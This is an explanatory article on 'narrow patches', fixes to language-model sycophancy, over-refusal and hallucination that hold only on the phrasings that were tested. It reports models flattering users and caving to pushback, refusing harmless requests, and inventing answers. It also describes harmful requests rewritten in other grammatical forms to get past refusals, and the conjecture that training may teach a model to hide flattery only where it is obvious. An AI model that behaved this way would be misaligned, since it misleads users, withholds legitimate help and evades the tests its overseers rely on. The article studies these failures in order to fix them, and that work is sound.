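# Narrow patches: when a fix to a language model's behavior works only on the tested phrasing

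## What a narrow patch is and how model behavior is corrected

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers often find faults in how their models behave, such as flattering people, refusing requests they should meet, or making up facts. They then make a change and check it on a set of test prompts. A narrow patch is a change that removes the failure on the tested prompts but leaves it largely in place on other prompts that call for the same behavior.

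### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. Users complained right away that the chatbot praised nearly everything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

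OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, describes how the company tested the update before release. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, "generally looked good", and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the good results. The company launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

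OpenAI traced the fault to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

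In the first public diagnosis, the day after the prompt change, an OpenAI employee said that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts and found that the old one included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback finished. The rollback could only restore the earlier model as it was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version was one of them.

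Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described the general worry to Fortune that week in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). Adler said a developer can tell a model not to be sycophantic, but may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". This was a conjecture, and Adler gave no measurements for it there, although *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* introduces tests that Adler ran on ChatGPT after the rollback. It's a good conjecture because a developer who looks only for obvious flattery would see the same test results from a model that had stopped flattering and from one that had become subtler about it.

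After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on those grounds, because the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*.

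### Sycophancy, refusal and hallucination

Sycophancy, as in the cereal cafe example, means agreeing with, deferring to or flattering a user more than the facts or merits warrant. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a checklist that a program can apply to real conversations. It covers whether the model pushes back, holds its position when a user challenges it, praises ideas in proportion to their merit, and speaks frankly. By that measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The same model can therefore seem much more or less sycophantic depending on which conversations the tester samples.

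Refusal means declining a request. It is often the right response, but models sometimes refuse requests they should answer. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop because the question contains the word "kill". Developers traditionally trained models either to help fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, says this can make a model brittle when a prompt hides what the user intends. OpenAI's newer approach trains the model to focus more on keeping its answer safe and less on what sort of person sent the request. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, which took effect in February 2026, it still listed "unnecessary refusals" among the things it had to fix.

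Hallucination means stating something false or unsupported as if it were known. For example, a user asks what a chart shows but forgets to attach it, and the model describes one anyway. OpenAI tested a similar case by deleting every image from a set of questions about charts. Its o3 model gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, and the newer gpt-5-thinking 9% of the time.

The alternative to hallucinating is often abstaining, which means answering "I don't know" or declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions, two small OpenAI models had similar accuracy, with o4-mini answering 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because the newer model abstained on about half of the questions.

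### Where a developer can correct a fault

The quickest way to correct a model's behavior is to edit the system prompt. This changes the text the model reads but not the model itself, so a developer can write the change in an evening and apply it to every user at once. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training, but the effect can still be substantial. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, tried a carefully written prompt on four current models and reports that the sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A blunter prompt that asked for a neutral, factual tone lowered the rates further, but more replies failed to acknowledge what the user was going through.

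Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. A developer pairs prompts with the replies the model should have given, then trains the model until it tends to give similar replies. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used this method to reduce the habit of adopting a user's stated opinion. It worked best after the researchers removed examples containing claims the model couldn't identify as true or false, presumably because a model can learn little from such examples about when to agree. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) trained models on examples of keeping a correct answer when the user pushes back. In one case this cut the rate at which a Llama model gave in by 32.9 points, but it also made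 the model much less likely to accept real evidence.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the developer supplies scores instead of example answers. The model writes several replies to a prompt, each reply is scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and used the scores as a reward. The sycophancy score on its offline test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the comparable new model. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The live figures matter more than the offline one because they come from whatever users typed.

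OpenAI also used rewards to reduce made-up answers. It gave the model tasks it could not complete, including requests with an important piece missing, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The missing-chart test above closely resembles that training, and the improvement on it was very large. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, against 44% for o3. The two tests use different measures, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but a large gain close to the training tasks and a small one further away is the pattern to look for when checking for a narrow patch.

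Both kinds of training are much slower than editing a prompt. The developer must build the data or the reward, run the training, and retest the whole model, because new weights can alter any behavior. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. In the sycophancy episode, OpenAI released a new system prompt two days after the faulty update, but didn't release GPT-5, which was trained with a sycophancy reward, until August.

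Researchers can also edit a model's internals directly. One method, pruning, sets a small number of weights to zero. Another, activation steering, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed adjustment to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares the two methods with each other and with prompting. Applying either edit takes little time. Most of the work is in finding which weights to prune or which adjustment to add, and this requires access to the model's internals.

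The slowest way to correct a fault is to remove its cause from the training data or the rewards, so that the next model doesn't learn it. This doesn't help models that already exist or are partway through training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company found the reward that had made its models talk about goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so it added an instruction to that model's prompt.

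A fix made in any of these places can be narrow. A system prompt may forbid flattery in words that the model applies only to compliments, and fine-tuning examples may all contain the same sentence. Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whom Goldman also interviewed, expected that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models. That may well be right, but a fix made through training can still be narrow.

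### An invented case

Suppose a company uses a language model as a quiz tutor. Its developers pick 200 multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. They add a sentence from the user, "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong, and the model switches to B on 120 of the 200. The developers write 2,000 fine-tuning examples in which the user says this sentence with a wrong letter and the tutor still gives the right answer. After training, the model switches to the wrong answer on only 10 questions, and the company ships the fix.

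A week later, a teacher watches the tutor correctly answer C. The student types "are you sure?" and the tutor apologizes and picks another letter. The developers measure this too, and find that "are you sure?" changed the answer on 100 of the 200 questions before the fix and on 90 after it.

The sentence "I think the answer is B" is the tested phrasing, meaning the wording and format of the prompts that the developers used to build or check the fix. "Are you sure?" is a held-out variant. It calls for the same behavior, keeping a correct answer when the user has offered no reason to drop it, but it differs from everything the developers used to build the fix. The fix is a narrow patch because the model seems to have learned to disregard a letter that the user proposes. That letter is a surface cue, a feature of the prompt that goes with the behavior in the training data but does not define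 it.

It matters that the student gave no reason. If the student had written "are you sure? My textbook says D, and here is the page", the tutor should have looked again, and changing its answer might have been sensible. It also matters that the tutor's first answer was right, because a tutor that rechecks a wrong answer and corrects it has done its job. Careful studies check for this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly and still answers correctly when the researchers swap the options around.

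The numbers in the tutor case are made up, but real models do treat the two prompts differently. In *Tracing mechanisms*, a Llama model gave in on 32.8% of questions when the user stated a wrong opinion once, and on 38.6% when the user pushed back without saying anything of substance. A Mistral model gave in to the empty pushback on only 10.7%, less than under any form of stated opinion. *Not One Belief* (2026) suggests why the two prompts might have different effects. Its experiments separate the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") from the particular answer the user names, and for short factual answers, the named answer accounts for almost all of the effect. "Are you sure?" names no answer, so a model that has learned only to ignore named answers can't apply what it learned to that question. Yet in an earlier experiment cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the question alone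 flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks.

In a close real parallel, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) had models write out their reasoning before answering. On questions with objective answers, this consistently reduced how often they followed a user's stated preference. When the user instead said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", reasoning helped some models and barely affected others. The comparison is only rough, because the second measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right.

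Few real fixes are as narrow as the tutor's. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained models with a reward that scored resistance to pressure separately from attention to evidence. The models also became less sycophantic, by 15 to 17 points, when a user suggested an answer in a form not included in the training. But they did not improve on moral sycophancy or on questions whose premise they should have challenged. As a way to stop models from caving in to pressure, the fix carried over to new wording rather well, but it was too narrow to stop sycophancy altogether.

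## Why a correction can attach to surface cues

The quiz tutor seems to have learned to ignore proposed letters. Its 2,000 training examples were correct and it learned to reproduce them, but they fit more than one rule.

### Several rules fit the same examples

The table shows three rules that the tutor could have learned. All three produce the right reply to every one of the 2,000 examples.

| Rule | User proposes a wrong letter (as in training) | User asks "are you sure?" | User proposes the right letter |
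|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a correct answer unless the user gives a reason to change it | Right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Disregard any letter the user proposes | Right answer | Rule doesn't apply, so the old habit remains | Right answer |
| Never choose the letter the user proposes | Right answer | Rule doesn't apply, so the old habit remains | Wrong answer |

Fine-tuning measures the probability the model assigns to each target reply, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. A model gives the same replies to the training examples whichever of the three rules it follows, so its score is the same and can't push it from one rule toward another. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness if the reward depends only on the reply.

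The rule that the model ends up with therefore depends on things the developers didn't choose, such as what the model could already do and how often each cue appeared. A rule about a fixed phrase is often easier to learn. The phrase appears in every example in the same words, while "the user has given no reason" requires some grasp of what counts as a reason. (Models don't store rules as sentences, of course, and a trained model may behave like a blend of all three.)

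A careful developer might hold out 200 of the examples for testing. This test would catch a model that had memorized particular questions, but not one that had learned the second or third rule, because the 200 examples contain the same sentence as the rest. To tell the rules apart, the developer needs prompts where the rules lead to different replies, like those in the last two columns.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical version of the argument for associations that a model picks up from its original training text. Suppose a prompt brings up two associations, a correct one and a shortcut. Under their assumptions,

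$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c} \times \frac{q_s}{q_c}$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi_c$ are the frequencies of the shortcut and the correct association in the training text, and $q_s$ and $q_c$ measure how strongly each favors its own answer. If the shortcut was 20 times as frequent and both are equally strong, the odds of the wrong answer are at least about 20 to 1.

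The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations. That is a strong assumption, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may avoid the error if it has seen the two cues together often enough to learn which one matters. In their example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong option, models usually avoided the error, with error rates of 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

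### How grammar affects refusals

The best evidence that this happens to real corrections comes from refusals. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took a public set of 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms without changing what it asked for. They gave all eight versions to 16 open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and the researchers counted a failure if any reply was harmful.

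Every model failed more often on at least one other form than on commands. The gap between commands and the worst form ranged from 15 percentage points for the larger Tulu-3 model to 71 points for the smaller Apertus model. In three of the eight model families, the larger model had the wider gap.

Counting the worst of ten tries makes the problem look bigger than it would to someone who asks once. For a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, which the researchers studied separately, the gap was 60 points over ten tries but 24 points when they took only the most likely reply. Choosing the worst form after seeing the results also inflates the gap. The researchers allowed for this by choosing the worst form again in each of 10,000 random resamplings of the prompts, and the gap remained for all 16 models.

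Klerings and colleagues tested whether the models fail to recognize harm in unfamiliar grammar. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its replies. They averaged the activity for harmful commands and, separately, for harmless commands on similar subjects. The probe then labeled each new prompt by which average its activity was closer to. It was right about 70% of the time, both on new commands and on the other seven forms.

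Guessing would get 50%, so this is a fairly weak probe, and it can't establish that the models' recognition of harm is intact. The task is hard, though, because the harmless prompts came from a set designed to look harmful. The argument depends mainly on accuracy not falling when the grammar changes. It didn't fall much, but a more sensitive probe might detect a drop that this one missed.

If a signal of harm is present in every form, something else must be affecting the refusals. The researchers looked for this other influence in the 2-billion-weight Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features. Each feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one recognizable property of the text, such as being in French. They found a feature that was more active on commands and also pushed the model toward refusing,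 then used activation steering to strengthen it while the model read a prompt.

Strengthening the feature made the model refuse all 97 harmful requests that it had previously answered in the seven other forms. Strengthening randomly chosen features produced a refusal only 18% of the time. So this feature affects refusals, even though it has no obvious connection to harm.

Refusal seems to depend on a combination of harmful-sounding content and the grammar of a command. When the researchers weakened the feature on harmful commands, the model gave harmful answers to only 8% of them. When they strengthened it on harmless requests that sounded harmful, the model refused roughly half to two-thirds of the ones it had answered before. In a separate check, three larger models almost never refused everyday commands. Klerings and colleagues found similar features in a Qwen and a Llama model with 7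 and 8 billion weights, but these are still small models, and the automatic labels describing the features are only approximate.

The researchers then looked at post-training data, the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In three public collections, between 59% and 87% of the English prompts ended in a command rather than a question. To test whether such a skew could cause the problem, they trained a Llama model three times from the same starting point. One run had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased only as commands, and one had them in a mixture of forms. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got at least one harmful reply in ten tries.

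| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Worst form after command-only training | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| The other six forms | 27–86% | 5–58% | 7–13% |

The middle column shows the results of a patch made narrow on purpose. A developer who tested only commands would have seen failures fall from 38% to zero, but failures in the worst form fell by only five points. The patch carried over partly to the other six forms, where failures fell by 12 to 36 points.

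Mixing the forms cut the failure rate in the worst form from 85% to 8%. But failures on plain commands rose from zero to 23%, which became the highest rate among the eight forms. The researchers suggest two likely reasons for this rise. Training now included fewer safety examples phrased as commands, and most of the other data still trained the model to carry commands out. They used only a tenth of the original data and think the effect might shrink with more. The model's scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions hardly changed.

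The safety examples for two of the model families in the study, Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, already had a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of their data, but those models still had gaps. Klerings and colleagues think the much larger amount of ordinary training data outweighed the safety examples. If they are right, a developer can write a well-varied set of corrections and still get a fix that depends on grammar.

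They don't present varied data as a general solution. Any collection of text is skewed in some way, and nobody can balance it against cues they haven't identified. Their tests also covered only English and only 100 harmful requests. Still, the training runs show that the phrasing of the examples can determine where a correction works when the model and the rest of the procedure stay the same.

### Harmless requests that resemble the training examples

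If a model learns to refuse on the basis of a surface cue, it should also refuse harmless requests that contain the cue. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking harmful training requests and removing only what made them harmful. They call what remains a refusal trigger. One example is a request for the steps to get documents out of an office filing cabinet legally and securely.

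Before safety training, a Llama model refused fewer than 4% of the leftovers. After training on refusals mixed with harmless examples, it refused 71%. The researchers then rewrote the leftovers to make them less and less like the originals. The model still refused 71% when the wording changed but the content stayed the same. Refusals fell to 64% when the rewrite could drop one person, thing or action, and to 45% when it could drop anything.

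So in this case the model responded less to the exact words than to the harmless subject matter that came with them. A developer who tested only by swapping synonyms would have concluded that the model's behavior was stable across wordings and missed this cue.

The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples of this kind with 248 built from the leftovers. The Llama model refused 96% of a set of school math problems when trained with the general examples, and 1% when trained with the matched ones. The matched examples address the ambiguity directly by pairing the same subject matter with a helpful answer, but they also raised harmful compliance on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%. Resemblance alone is unlikely to explain the 96%, because school math looks nothing like a harmful request. That model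 had probably also learned to refuse almost anything.

The wording of the target replies can create a shortcut too. Many safety examples begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on the same 256 harmful requests with and without the stock sentence, and tested the models on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these questions, a Llama model trained on the reasons alone answered 71%, while the version trained with the stock sentence first answered 39%. On one test of harmful prompts, both versions complied with 2% of the requests. On another, the version trained on reasons alone complied with 6% and the other with 2%.

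The wording of the refusal was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock sentence with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of the harmless questions. When they used 15 different refusal sentences instead of one, it answered 55%. A likely explanation is that a fixed opening is very easy to predict. The model has to produce the opening before writing anything about the request itself, and in the training data one alarming word is often enough to predict which opening comes next.

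To test the link with single words, they trained separate models for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", keeping the stock sentence only in replies to requests that contained the chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256. Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its own keyword. For "shoot", the answer rate fell from 88% to 72%, while models trained with the other keywords stayed at 88% or above. The effect was weaker for the other keywords. The answer rate for "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% in the "money" model, but it also fell to 42% in each of the others, so most of the drop did not depend on the keyword. With only 50 test questions per keyword, the six-point difference between those models amounts to three questions. Still, for all five keywords, the answer rate was lowest in the model trained to associate that keyword with the stock sentence.

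### Familiar names and made-up answers

For hallucination, the surface cue may be whether the model recognizes a name. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit that researchers found by tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered simple questions about people. The circuit, a group of connected features, is on by default and leads the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. When the question is about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names switch the circuit off and the model answers. The circuit stays on for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, and the model declines to answer.

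The researchers tested this by artificially switching on the "known answer" features, and the model quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess. Anthropic reports that the same error can happen naturally when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognizing the name turns off the default "I can't answer", and the model makes up something plausible. The company also says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts.

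This would make it easy to test abstention badly. Suppose a developer trains a model to say "I don't know" and tests it with invented names. A model that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar will do very well, but it may still make things up about people who appear only rarely in its training data, so the test needs to include some of their names too.

Later experiments support the link between familiarity and abstention in at least one other model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a direction in the activity of Gemma-4-12B that tracks how familiar a name is. Pushing the activity toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing it the other way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the study's 12 models that refused on its own, so the steering result comes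 from a single model.

Other models have the familiarity signal but hardly use it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. Measures of internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. But out of 42 famous athletes, the four models answered fully correctly about 0, 2, 10 and 19, in order of size. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they refused twice. Recognizing a name is evidently much easier than knowing the facts about the person, and a model abstains only if something in its training has connected the familiarity signal to abstaining.

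Familiar names also draw models to wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models were right 45% of the time when they picked a little-known name and 3% when they picked a very popular one, with about the same confidence in both cases. When the correct answer was "none of the above", they chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34%.

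Dates can also act as a cue. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked a small Qwen model 784 factual questions, some about events after its training data ended and some about obscure older facts. The model declined to answer 147 questions, all about the later events. It answered all 153 obscure older questions, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date, rather than uncertainty, trigger abstention. That seems mostly right, but the date can't be the whole trigger, because the model also gave wrong answers to many of the later questions. Kazei had also written 330 of those questions to elicit refusals, which makes the contrast starker than it would be in ordinary use.

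Familiarity doesn't explain every made-up answer. Hu and colleagues also gave models descriptions that fit two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. When the model had to give only a name, between 2.5% and 37% of its choices were wrong, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so it had failed to use facts it could recall. This fits a strong association with one scientist better than a switch that turns on for any familiar name.

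*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader account that also covers questions without names, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The study compared how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights leaned toward answering and toward abstaining just before they wrote their first word. The models leaned less toward answering when a question was unanswerable, so they had some information about the problem, but they still favored answering over abstaining 27% of the time. The parts that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while the parts that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean toward answering.

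When Nguyen and colleagues made the later parts stronger, unsupported answers to unanswerable questions fell from about 30% to 20%, but needless abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32% to about 42%. The model had become more reluctant to answer in general, and a developer who tested it only on unanswerable questions would have recorded an improvement.

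## Stating what the fix must change

When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the parts of a model that promote abstaining, the model made up fewer answers but declined more questions it could have answered. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer set out to change, so the developer should write down the goal before running any test. Otherwise, if the fix fails on some group of prompts, the developer can too easily redefine the goal to exclude them.

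This is especially easy with sycophancy, because "less sycophantic" can mean that a model agrees with fewer false statements, praises people less, backs down less often when a user objects, or endorses less bad conduct. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* Of these, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual error, 12 covered explicit praise, and only one covered quieter forms of deference to a user's supposed ability, such as lowering standards. They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the researchers disagreed a lot about which behaviors count. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference expressed through tone averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

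### How benchmarks divide sycophancy

Three well-known benchmarks measure different things. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues) tests whether a model changes its answer when the user disputes it. After the model answers a factual question, the user disagrees, first simply and then with an appeal to credibility, a justification and a citation. The benchmark counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

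A 2022 benchmark by Perez and colleagues tests whether a model mirrors the user's opinions. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question in politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of replies that match the user's views, so 50% is neutral.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures what it calls social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", or desired self-image. The paper compares 11 models with people answering the same requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They also avoided clear guidance 84% of the time, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem 88% of the time, compared with 60%. The benchmark also presents both sides of a dispute, each in the first person. In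 48% of disputes, the models told each party that they were not in the wrong.

A model can do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on another. OpenAI reported a large drop in sycophancy for GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model still scores as substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They also note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which weakens the comparison.

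Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by running all three benchmarks on the same three small open models, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives scores for the base model, which has only learned to predict text, the model after fine-tuning on example conversations, and the finished model.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
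|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals from right to wrong (SycEval) | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6% | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9% | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7% |
| Mirrored opinions (Perez) | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7% | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5% | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5% | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8% | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0% |

In all three models, reversals fell between the base and fine-tuned versions while the other two scores rose. Base models are awkward to test because they often produce malformed replies, and SmolLM3 went through an extra stage between its base and fine-tuned versions, after which its reversal rate was only 24.5%. The later stages of Tülu 3 give a cleaner comparison. Between fine-tuning and release, its reversals fell by 5 points while its mirrored opinions rose by 9. A developer who had promised only "less sycophancy" could report either number.

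Even giving in to a wrong answer may be more than one behavior. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model already shifted toward an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every version with further training dropped them more often than its base did. (The base models that Yang and colleagues tested reversed themselves often, perhaps because many of the rebuttals came with arguments and citations.)

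These are nearly the same two prompts as in the quiz tutor case, so the tutor's failure on "are you sure?" might come from a different part of its training than the failure its developers fixed. That doesn't excuse the fix, because both failures leave a student with a wrong answer. The company can reasonably want one repair to cover both, but it has to say so in advance.

### One behavior or several

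*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that setting 1,000 of a Llama model's weights to zero cut the rate at which it gave in on factual questions from 57% to 38%. The edit did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy. The Llama model's score for overly positive feedback on people's work hardly changed (49.4% before, 49.9% after), and a Qwen model's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. Zeroing random weights in the Llama model moved the feedback score by five points, so the Qwen rise may well be noise. On ELEPHANT's open-ended questions, the scores fell by only one or two points from above 93%. Some scores fell further, such as Llama's on a test of moral judgments, which dropped from 33% to 28%.

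A patch is narrow only if it fails on prompts that call for *the same behavior*, and rejecting a false answer may not be the same behavior as giving a frank opinion of a poem. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the edit is a narrow patch. When a fix for one kind of sycophancy doesn't work on another, the two kinds may be different behaviors that need separate fixes.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used activation steering to push models toward agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true ones, or praising the user. In a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, steering toward false agreement changed its rate by about 17 points on average, and changed neither of the other behaviors by much more than one. The separation was less clean in a Llama model, where steering that changed praise by 39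 points also changed another behavior by 8. The researchers had also added the praise to the replies, and such praise may be easier to separate from the other behaviors than the kind models write unprompted.

It is less clear whether giving in on facts and giving in on opinions are the same behavior. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained a probe to detect when a model gives in on a false claim, then tested it on cases where the model drops a neutral stance to endorse an opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.91 in a Gemma model but only 0.61 in a Llama model. So the two could be one behavior in the Gemma model and separate behaviors in the Llama model.

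There is a reasonable case for treating sycophancy as a single trait. The theory behind ELEPHANT groups agreement, praise and vague advice together because all three protect the user's self-image. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) splits perceived sycophancy into three facets, but models instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all of them. Yang and colleagues also found a steering direction using only mirrored-opinion questions, and adding it made open-ended replies more sycophantic. On a 100-point scale, the score rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, though it barely changed in OLMo 3. If one tendency causes every kind of sycophancy, a fix that works on only one kind does not address the cause and is rightly called a narrow patch.

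These results are weaker than they look. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a steering direction computed from a mixture of behaviors overlaps with each of them, so it can change several at once even if they are separate. And a model instructed to be sycophantic will presumably produce everything people associate with the word. The evidence that praise and agreement are separate seems fairly good, but the rest is unresolved. A developer doesn't need to settle the question. One who believes sycophancy is a single trait can promise that a fix will improve every kind, but then has to test them all.

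### Writing the claim

A usable claim names the behavior, the range of prompts, the expected fall in failures, and what must stay the same.

The behavior needs a description precise enough for two people to agree on whether a given reply is a failure. "Less praise" won't do, because some praise is deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define the excess as

$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

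where $P$ is the amount of praise in the reply and $W$ is the amount the situation warrants. $W$ rises with the quality of what the user did and falls with the ability one would expect of that user. A child who solves 5 + 5 may deserve warm praise that would be absurd for a mathematics professor. Even with this definition, people differ. Two experienced schoolteachers who labeled replies for excessive praise reached an agreement of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

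The range is the set of users, subjects, languages and conversation lengths that the fix should cover. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry questions, so a developer who tested only chemistry would see almost none of the problem.

The expected drop in failure rate should be a number for each group of prompts, compared with the rate before the fix. An average over all groups can hide a group that barely improved, like the worst grammatical form in *Mood Matters*. The list of behaviors that must stay the same guards against a model that passes by becoming rigid, overcautious or unhelpful.

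For the invented quiz tutor, the developers might write this:

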